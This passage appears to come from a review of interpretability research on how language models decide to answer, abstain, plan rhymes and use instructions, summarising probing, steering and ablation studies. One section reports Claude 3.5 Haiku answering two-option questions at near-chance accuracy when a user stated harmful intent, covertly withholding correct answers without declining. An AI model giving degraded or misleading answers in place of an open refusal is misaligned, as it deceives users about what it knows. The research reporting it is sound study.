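Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features in the original model:

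- When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.
- When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- When they activated the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question, Haiku still did not decline.

The last result differs from what the graph predicts. The other interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

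The circuit can also misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, it declined to answer. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku decline this question too. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to turn off the refusal even though the model lacked the fact, so it produced a plausible guess. If this is right, some invented answers occur because the model selects the type of response before it has any content for it.

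### Known and unknown names in open models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found a similar signal in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

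They then looked for features at the last token of each name. To find them they used sparse autoencoders, which resemble the transcoders behind attribution graphs but reconstruct the residual stream instead of the MLP outputs. For each feature $j$ they computed

$$s_j=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities of that kind on which the feature is active. They kept the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it could not be a detector for obscure basketball players or obscure films alone. In Gemma 2 2B it responded to "Michael Joordan", to the film "20 Angry Men" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". A matching feature responded to the real names. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

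Adding the unknown-entity direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write in that direction made it decline much less often. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The larger Gemma and Llama showed the same pattern more weakly.

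Ferrando and colleagues did not train their autoencoders on refusals. The autoencoders came from the base model, which has no training in when to decline, yet adding their directions changed what the chat model did. This suggests that later training connected an existing representation of familiarity to declining, which fits Haiku's behaviour with and without the chat template. The result calls for some caution because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself.

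The known-or-unknown signal at a name's last token influences both whether the model answers and which facts reach the position where the answer starts. In Gemma, certain attention heads in later layers carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even for famous people, while adding the known-entity direction increased it.

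### A harmful purpose and a wrong answer

A model can also withhold information without declining. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement that the user intended harm came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. The base model, before chat training, still answered every question correctly.

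With the harmful statement present, the model still represented which option was correct. A feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The error arose in attention heads that normally read from the correct option and carry its letter forward. These heads often read from the wrong option instead, which rules out a late layer simply flipping a correct choice.

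The team traced the change to a feature that is usually active when Haiku detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative. At the position where the heads form their queries, this "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with harm-related features on the options and lowers the attention they receive. Suppressing the feature restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

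Reducing the harm-related feature on the correct option did not reliably help, although increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic presents all of this as preliminary, and the team suspects that the harm signal is spread over more layers and features than they captured. (Other experiments indicate that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the choice to refuse it.)

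With two options, 48.1% is close to chance, so the harmful statement seems to disrupt how Haiku selects an answer. There is little sign that Haiku systematically picks the wrong one. Still, a feature associated with one type of response changed the content of another before the model wrote anything.

### Abstention as a decision

The Batkin and Jordan questions differ in whether the model recognises a name. Often a model has some information and could reasonably either answer or abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a two-stage decision in which the model forms a degree of confidence in its best answer, then compares that confidence with a threshold.

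They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's actual accuracy, served as its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of them, although every question had a correct option. To see what drove this, the team fitted

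$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D),$$

where $C$ is confidence from the first round, $D$ is the share of 20 other runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The fitted threshold, at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, was a confidence of about 77%. Near that point, ten more points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

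Confidence had about nine times the effect of difficulty on whether GPT-4o abstained, and far more effect than the question's wording or the availability of relevant documents. But predicting abstention from confidence improved the log-likelihood by only about 11% over assuming the same abstention rate for every question, so much of what determines whether GPT-4o abstains remains unexplained.

Instructions also shift the threshold. When told to abstain below a stated level of confidence, GPT-4o abstained more often as that level rose, though it was more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time once the stated level reached about 46%.

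#### Steering confidence

GPT-4o's activations are not public, so the team ran the causal test on Gemma 3 27B. They built a steering vector from activations at the last prompt token, subtracting the average over 25 low-confidence questions from the average over 25 high-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of a separate set of questions. Adding the vector at its greatest strength cut this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. These changes to the activations were at most 6% of the typical length of a residual-stream vector, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used, so they are less likely to have pushed the model into an unnatural state.

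It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of its effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the answer options. But Gemma abstains exactly when the abstention option is more probable than every answer option, so such a shift is nearly the same as abstaining less. The vector also came from questions ranked by the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining, so it could equally represent a preference for answering.

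#### Answering first, correcting later

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind such decisions in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included ones with no definite answer and ones whose supporting text was missing. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an expression of doubt, such as "Unsure" ($\mathcal{A}$), and all others ($\mathcal{C}$). Using the logits $z_t(x)$ at the last prompt position, they computed

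$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}z_t(x).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model is about to start an answer. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model did in its full response 97.6% of the time. On average, $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for $\Delta$, typically about 5% of all heads and MLPs. Through roughly the first 80% of the layers, contributions pushed towards answering, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. Later contributions pushed towards abstaining but were often too weak to outweigh the earlier ones. The model therefore gave many of its wrong answers even though it had detected a problem with the question. A simple classifier that read each important component's contribution separately was 10.6 percentage points more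 accurate than the sign of $\Delta$ at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

This order is the reverse of the one in Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition overrides it. Both descriptions could be right, because the models and questions differ, and an unfamiliar name is a different problem from a missing document. The components' effects also don't fully match their names. Removing the ones that supposedly promote abstention changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. But removing the ones that supposedly promote answering also made the models answer more, changing 31.7% of decisions in that direction and only 3.4% in the other. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components mainly separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

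### Decisions that precede pages of reasoning

Early selection predicts the 97.6% agreement, but the stepwise account can also explain it. Under any account, a model has to compute its first token at the last prompt position. If that token begins an apology, the rest of the apology may follow from the words already written, without any stored choice to decline. The same applies to Haiku's "I apologize" and to one-token multiple-choice answers. A better test would use a choice that the first token does not reveal.

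Reasoning models provide a test of the early-selection account because they may write hundreds of tokens before acting. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests along with a list of software tools, and recorded whether the model eventually called a tool. They trained linear probes to predict this from activations just before the first reasoning token.

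The probes' AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to a random case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of them. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's first prediction matched its last one over 80% of the time.

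Adding or subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of case changed the decision in 11% to 79% of examples at the highest steering strength. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning drifted towards the tool and it set the volume to 100. A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed a decision.

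These results are weaker evidence for early selection than they appear. A request with no suitable tool will usually end without a tool call, so the probe may be detecting that mismatch rather than a choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues also applied the steering vector throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that a choice made before the reasoning would have lasted through it. The predictions match the outcome in four cases out of five, so reasoning could still change some decisions.

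Whether the reasoning will succeed is harder to predict. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Afzal and colleagues (2025) trained probes that predicted success with 60–76% accuracy before the model had written a token.

### Six attributes of a whole response

Dong and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find a response's later properties in the prompt's activations. They chose six attributes that cannot be inferred from the first token, two each for structure, content and behaviour.

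| Attribute | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow an ordinary instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps |
| Character choice | Continue a story by introducing an animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which of five options |
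| Answer confidence | Analyse a difficult question, then choose | Whether the choice was correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then agree or express doubt | Whether that verdict matched the truth |

The main experiments used the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. Each model wrote its most likely response, and the team labelled it. They discarded stories with an animal in the first two words and responses that opened with the chosen option. They then trained probes with one hidden layer on activations from the prompt, trying different model layers and probe sizes.

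Predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and more weakly for the base models. For both kinds of model, predictions of the other four attributes were clearly better than chance (25% for the animal, 20% for the option and 50% for each of the two behavioural attributes). Dong and colleagues infer that training on conversations contributes more to planning structure than to planning content.

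The probes also worked on data from a different source. One trained on grade-school maths problems could predict the number of steps for competition problems, though less accurately. Small probes were enough, with little improvement beyond 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the attribute. Structural attributes were most readable in the middle layers and content attributes in later ones. Behavioural attributes were about equally readable in all layers after the first few.

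The team compared chat models from four families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, to see how size affected the prediction of response length and choice of animal. Within each family, these attributes were easier to predict for larger models. Size did not explain the differences between families.

When asked to estimate the length of their responses in advance, the chat models did far worse than the probes, and the base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths. Evidently, models cannot always report information that a probe can read.

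#### The dip in the middle

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at points throughout the response for two attributes, the choice of animal and the correctness of an answer. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with an overall plan, then producing text more locally, word by word, and then returning to the plan as the text makes the outcome clearer. Esakkiraja's probes showed a similar dip in accuracy.

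An early choice can persist through a dip, because later positions can still read it from the last prompt position and don't need to carry it until they use it. The stepwise account can also explain the rise at the end, since fewer animals fit a nearly complete story.

#### Planning or predictability?

More seriously, the prompt itself may make these attributes predictable. A question about the importance of oceans invites a longer response than a request for a synonym, and a probe could learn this without the model having chosen a length. Dong and colleagues compare their probes with chance, not with a classifier that sees only the wording of the prompt. They point out that some attributes are hard to read in the earliest layers, so the model must compute something before a probe can find them, but this could be an understanding of the question rather than a plan for the response.

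The team also added examples by cutting responses off shortly before the animal or answer appeared, and they kept each response and its shortened versions together in either the training or the test set. If the main scores include these examples, some of the accuracy comes from activations partway through a response.

Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences what the model writes. Other researchers have since used patching to test this.

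### What a stored choice should do

The early-selection account makes a prediction that readable information alone does not. Suppose a model is about to continue a story with a sentence about an owl. Let $h$ be the part of its activations at the last prompt position that represents the owl, and let $\tilde h$ be the matching part from a run that leads to a rabbit. Researchers replace $h$ with $\tilde h$ and hold the first words of the original sentence fixed. For some later token $y_t$, the account predicts

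$$P\bigl(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t},\,do(h=\tilde h)\bigr)\neq P\bigl(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\bigr),$$

and the change should favour "rabbit". Fixing the earlier words keeps the replacement from acting through the first word. The stepwise account predicts little change, since the model would work out a suitable animal again from the prompt and the words so far.

If later words depend on the stored choice, preventing the model from reading the position that holds it while writing those words should weaken the choice's influence. If researchers let the model write the whole sentence after the replacement, the words before the animal should also change wherever an owl and a rabbit need different ones. For example, an owl might swoop down from a branch. Failing to find these effects would count against early selection, but not decisively, because the model could store the same choice at several positions.

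### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best evidence that a model can select content in advance comes from a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected the attribution graph for "rabbit" to show the model improvising, combining the need for a rhyme with the meaning of the sentence only at the last word.

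The attribution graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. Features representing the first line's final sound activated features for possible rhymes at the line break, including "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to Haiku writing "rabbit" seven words later.

Lindsey and colleagues first kept the original words of the second line and measured the probability of its last word. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and activating a feature for "green" made "green" more likely as the last word. The same change at any other token had no effect. Since the words in between were unchanged, the new ending could not have come from a different beginning. The early-selection account predicts this result.

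The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which prepare for phrases such as "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model produced a connecting word that suited "habit" instead. The couplet therefore meets Hanna and Ameisen's standard for planning, which requires one representation to cause both the later word and earlier words that allow it to follow.

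To test how general this was, the team activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and had Haiku write a new second line for each. Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line mentioned the moon's "gentle light", and Haiku had originally ended the second with "night". With "green" active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" active, it described a lone white rabbit on a moonlit path. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so activating the features overrode the poem's rhyme scheme.

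Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed them in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan a rhyme. Rhyme is also an unusually favourable case for planning, because the last word of a line has to meet a requirement known before the line begins. Most sentences in a chat response have no such requirement. Researchers have also used patching to test rhyming in open models.

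There is some evidence that a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, behaves the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the planned ending before the model reached it. Anthropic warns that these descriptions are sometimes false. Even an accurate description, like a probe, cannot establish that the model uses the information described.

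## The stepwise account: the prompt consulted again at every token

Most words in a chat response are less constrained than a rhyme, and according to the stepwise account a model does not need to choose them in advance. Suppose it has answered the bakery question as far as "Marta Oyelaran was running it in 1995, and it is now in". Attention heads at "in" can still read from the prompt that the user wants a country and that the bakery moved to Leeds, and from the response so far that the first half of the question has been answered. So the model could wait until this point to choose the country.

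A detailed plan could also become unusable, because the software often picks each token at random from those the model rates as likely. If the response began with "It" instead of "Marta", it would probably give the country first and the founder second. A model that processes the prompt and its own output again at each step can continue from either beginning.

Some findings from earlier sections fit the stepwise account. Lin and colleagues found that the set of active retrieval heads changes from token to token. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that function vectors tended to work only when they were taken from just before an answer.

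According to the stepwise account, probes like those of Dong and colleagues succeed because they detect breadcrumbs, the by-products of predicting the next token. To start its answer with "Marta", for example, a model may need to represent that the question asks for a person and then a country. That representation is also useful ten words later, and a probe could find it at the last prompt position even if the model computed it only to predict the first word.

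### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues tested how much of a model's preparation for later tokens is breadcrumbs and how much is pre-caching, which means computing something now only because it will be useful later.

The difference lies in the training signal. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ stand for the model's weights as used at position $i$. Because later positions read from earlier ones, the total gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) is

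$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_i\Bigl(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Bigr).$$

The first term trains the computation at position $i$ to predict the next token, and the second trains it to help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained models without the second term, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but its training doesn't shape the computation there to help later tokens, so any help it finds there comes from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, the amount by which its loss exceeds an ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

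The first test used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step the model received a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$ it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it just had to repeat $x_n$. Computing each sine as its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once, but the sine is not needed for the output at that step. With $p=0.3$, a two-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. With ordinary training, the model learned to compute the sines in advance even at $p=0.01$, when about nine in ten were never needed.

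Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model purely for the next token, using the ordinary model's stored activations as context. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seemed to raise the ordinary model's loss on the current token by only about 0.02 nats.

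In 2024 this was good support for breadcrumbs in small models. It is now mainly of historical interest, partly because the gap grew with model size in the Pythia family. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible at that size.

#### Preparation that is not a plan

Two years later, Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models against 2.53 for ordinary ones. The myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that the ordinary ones did, compared with a reduction of about 11% in Wu's GPT-2 experiment. Myopic training did little harm to the tiny models' grammar, since probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model.

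Their experiment on Gemma 2 2B seems to point the other way. They removed one feature at a time from the residual stream at position $i$ and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, the ratio

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that mostly affect later tokens and low for those that mostly affect the next one. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the same residual stream. If pre-caching were the source of this look-ahead, the maps should have relied most on features with a high $Q$. They relied on those features less than on the others, and Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

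The two results are compatible if much pre-caching does not involve planning a response. In the induction circuit, a head at "Oy" records that the preceding token was "Marta". This record may do little to help predict the token after "Oy", but a later head uses it to find the surname. Rofin and colleagues built a toy task that requires a two-layer circuit of this type, and myopic models could not learn the task. A model can thus index its prompt for later lookup without choosing any of the response. The stepwise account depends on this kind of preparation, so a large myopia gap is not evidence against it.

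A small gap wouldn't be evidence against early selection either. If a model represents the choice to decline at the last prompt position, that representation helps it predict the first word of the apology, so training could produce it without any signal from later tokens. The representation would then be a breadcrumb, but it would also be a stored choice if later words depended on it. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs explain why training produces a feature, and they leave open whether later words depend on it.

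*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for space in the same activations. The researchers modified the transformer so that a special extra token follows every ordinary one. The model predicts at the extra token, and the ordinary token's activations serve mainly as memory for later positions. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

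If the best features for predicting the next token were always the best for later tokens too, separating the two jobs should not help. But much of the improvement came from the extra computation. A control model that had the same extra tokens but still combined both jobs was only about 0.02 nats worse than the separated model, and this difference hardly varied with size. Competition between the two jobs seems real but small at these scales, much as Wu and colleagues found with a different method.

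How far ahead a model prepares probably depends on what it has to write. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compressed the activations that precede an output into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes carried about later tokens. On text from an artificial grammar, they carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, where a good first step depends on the destination, the amount of information stayed high for tokens much further ahead.

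### Where an instruction takes effect

If a model consults the prompt as it writes, an instruction should matter most where the model produces its response. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They gave models a short text and an instruction to judge it, and compared activations at the text tokens with those at the output tokens.

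There were five judgements, each with a yes-or-no answer and 5,000 texts:

- whether a sentence is grammatical
- whether it contains a stereotype
- whether its reasoning makes sense
- whether a described situation is plausible
- whether a conclusion about a short story, from a test of reasoning about people's beliefs, fits the events

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. One version of the prompt had the instruction before the text, another had it after, and a third replaced it with four worked examples. At every layer, Waldis and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes to predict the correct judgement, one from the average activation over the text's tokens and the other from the average over the output tokens. The probes passed checks with control tasks.

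Across the three versions, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way at the text's tokens and 2.2 at the output tokens. When the text comes before the instruction, its tokens cannot attend to the instruction, because attention only covers earlier tokens. The models therefore encoded about as much of the information needed for the judgement when the instruction had not yet appeared as when it had.

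Waldis and colleagues then compared probe accuracy with the models' own accuracy across models, tasks and prompts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures rank every pair of cases in the same order and −1 if they always disagree. Tau was 0.62 for the output tokens, so the two measures ranked about 81% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. For the text's tokens it was −0.15.

That contrast is weaker within a single task. Across individual examples, the correlation at the text's tokens was positive for every task, from 0.15 to 0.37, though always lower than at the output tokens. On the belief task, both correlations were weak (0.15 and 0.22).

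Part of the closer match at the output may also be automatic, because a probe that reads the vector for a "yes" the model has already written can use the word itself. This explanation is worth checking, since the output probes matched the models' behaviour best in the early layers, where a token's vector still mostly represents the word.

#### Blocking the instruction

To test cause and effect, Waldis and colleagues put the instruction first and blocked attention to it, either from the tokens of the text alone or from every token after the instruction.

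| Change in percentage points | Text cannot read the instruction | Nothing after the instruction can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | −4.0 | −58.0 |
| Probe accuracy at the text's tokens | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Probe accuracy at the output tokens | minor change | −3.0 |

The first column is good evidence that the models mostly did not need the instruction while processing the text. Some tasks differed from the average, with accuracy falling by 13 points on grammar and rising by 6 on the belief task.

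The 58-point drop is harder to interpret. It took the models' accuracy from about 66% to roughly 8%, well below the 50% that random "yes" or "no" answers would score, so in most cases they had probably stopped answering yes or no. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the instruction may remove cues about the format of the answer, and they treat the drop as an upper limit on the effect they were looking for. The 3-point fall in probe accuracy suggests that the judgement itself largely survived.

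Other changes to the instruction also had more effect at the output than at the text's tokens. Asking an unrelated question, how many times the letter "a" appeared, lowered probe accuracy by 10 points at the output tokens and by 2 at the text's tokens. Telling the models to say "no" for "yes" cut the accuracy of their answers by up to 20.9 points but had only a minor effect on either set of probes.

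#### Scale and instruction tuning

The information that probes could read increased more with model size at the output tokens than at the text's tokens. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), it rose by 46% at the output tokens and 30% at the text's tokens. For OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the increases were 30% and 20%.

Base and instruction-tuned models had nearly the same information at the text's tokens, but the tuned models had substantially more at the output tokens and gave better answers. Waldis and colleagues infer that instruction tuning mostly changes how a model expresses what it has encoded. This is consistent with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a chat model declines questions using a signal for unfamiliar names that its base model already had.

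### Inferring an answer and choosing its label

A model that says "no" when it should say "yes" may have made the right judgement but chosen the wrong word to express it. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, found a way to separate the judgement from the choice of word. In their main task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts contained worked examples labelled either "true" and "false" or with an arbitrary pair of words, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

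Their test used activation patching at the last prompt token. Suppose the model reads one pair of sentences under the true/false labels and would answer "true". In a second run, it reads a different pair under the cat/dog labels and would answer "dog". The researchers copy the residual-stream vector at one layer from the first run into the second. If the vector encodes the answer but not yet the word for it, the second run should now produce "cat", the cat/dog label that corresponds to "true".

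In Gemma 7B, the outcome depended on the layer:

1. **Layers 1–17.** The model mostly still said "dog", so the answer had not yet formed at this position.
2. **Layers 18–20.** In nearly all settings, at least 70% of outputs switched to the predicted label, here "cat".
3. **Layers 21–27.** The model increasingly said "true", because the copied vector already contained the first run's label.

Tao and colleagues call the two stages inference and verbalization. They found the same order in Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and for judging film reviews as well as sentence pairs. The results were less clear for sorting news articles into four topics. Some patched outputs were words with roughly the right meaning that were not on the list of labels, such as "science" or "politics".

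Tao and colleagues also tested whether the copied vector carried the answer itself or only a general description of the sentences, from which the second run could work out the answer. They gave the first run a different task, such as telling government documents from fiction, while the second still judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The second run often gave the first run's answer, starting at about the same layers. The other task was not in the second run's prompt, so the answer must have come with the vector. The effect varied a good deal in size between tasks, and Tao and colleagues treat this experiment as supplementary.

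A Gemma model thus represents an answer at the last prompt position before it represents the word for that answer. This is close to what early selection requires, since in a longer response the model could read the answer directly from that position when producing later tokens. But these responses were a single label that the model had to produce immediately, so the answer should also be present at that point under the stepwise account.

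### Telling a stored choice from a fresh reading

The attention-blocking experiment has the same problem. The model produces its one-word judgement from the last prompt position, which comes after the instruction, so blocking the instruction for every later token prevents the model from reading it at all. The result shows that the model has to read the instruction somewhere after the text, but not that it reads it again while writing. A model that read the instruction only at the last prompt position and settled its whole response there would fail the test in the same way.

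To separate the two accounts, researchers would need a longer response and an intervention that starts partway through it. They would let the model process the prompt normally, keep the first few words of the response fixed, and then change the information available at later positions.

| Change after the first few words | Stepwise account predicts | Early-selection account predicts |
|---|---|---|
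| Block the instruction | The rest stops following the instruction | The rest keeps to the choice already made |
| Block the end of the prompt and the words so far, but leave the instruction readable | The rest still follows the instruction | The rest loses the choice, unless the model stored it elsewhere |
| Replace the instruction's stored keys and values with those of another instruction | The rest follows the new instruction | The rest follows the original |

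Replacing the instruction is probably the best of these, because the model still has a well-formed instruction to read and is less likely to lose the format of its answer. In the bakery prompt, researchers could wait until the model has written "Marta Oyelaran was running it in 1995, and it is now in", then replace the keys and values at "country" with those from a prompt that asks "which city is it in now?". The words so far suit either question. If the model continues with "Leeds", it was still relying on the word "country". If it continues with "the United Kingdom", it had the information from somewhere else.

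That second outcome would not establish early selection. The tokens after "country" may carry a summary of the question, and a model that reads this summary later could still be working out the answer while it generates the response. Researchers would also have to replace the activations at those tokens to test whether they encode "the user wants a country" or "United Kingdom".

The strict stepwise account may hold for some models and some features of a response but not for others. The couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counts against it for that rhyme, but some open models keep drawing information from the word they have to rhyme with.

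## Copying or transformation: what breaks when each kind of head is removed

A model should depend most on its induction heads if the copying account is right, and on its function-vector heads if the transformation account is right. Researchers can test this by removing each kind of head from the same model and seeing what the model can no longer do.

### Twelve models, two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt ran this test on seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every attention head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and the function-vector score that Todd and colleagues devised. In each model, they counted the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores as function-vector heads.

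In seven of the twelve models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the top 10% or 20% of heads by induction score therefore removes many function-vector heads too.

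Earlier studies, which had not allowed for this, found that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model handles a new case correctly after a few worked examples. At first, Yin and Steinhardt found the same. They removed 1–20% of heads by replacing their outputs with average outputs, then tested the models on 19 tasks not used to score the heads, with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. The more heads they removed, the closer the two effects became.

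They then repeated the test, this time sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had similar effects. Much of the harm that earlier studies attributed to the loss of induction heads probably came from removing heads that did both jobs.

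This is good evidence for the transformation account on few-shot tasks, but the comparison slightly favored the function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's causal effect on tasks much like the ones in the test, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Heads selected for improving answers on one set of tasks would probably matter on a similar set.

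Removing a group of heads can also have little effect because the heads counteract each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts in which a hidden rule labelled pairs of numbers A or B. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, eight of the heads that respond to the task supported the correct label and six opposed it. Removing the eight lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the other by 0.25 nats. Removing the six raised it by 0.29 nats, and removing all fourteen barely changed it. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4% without the six opposing heads, so the model was poor at this task either way. Wang did not examine induction heads, but they might also counteract each other, in which case a result close to the random baseline would understate what individual heads do.

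### Why the choice of measure reverses the result

The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson's measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

One reason is that this drop in loss mostly reflects copying, as Şahin and colleagues found, but many few-shot tasks need an answer that is not in the prompt.

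Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design, and their results suggest a second reason for it. They removed 9% of the heads and tracked the damage at each position in the text. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Olsson's measure is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, so damage that is equal at both cancels out. In the ordinary version of the model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for late tokens, so the reversal there seems to come from the subtraction and not from induction heads mattering more.

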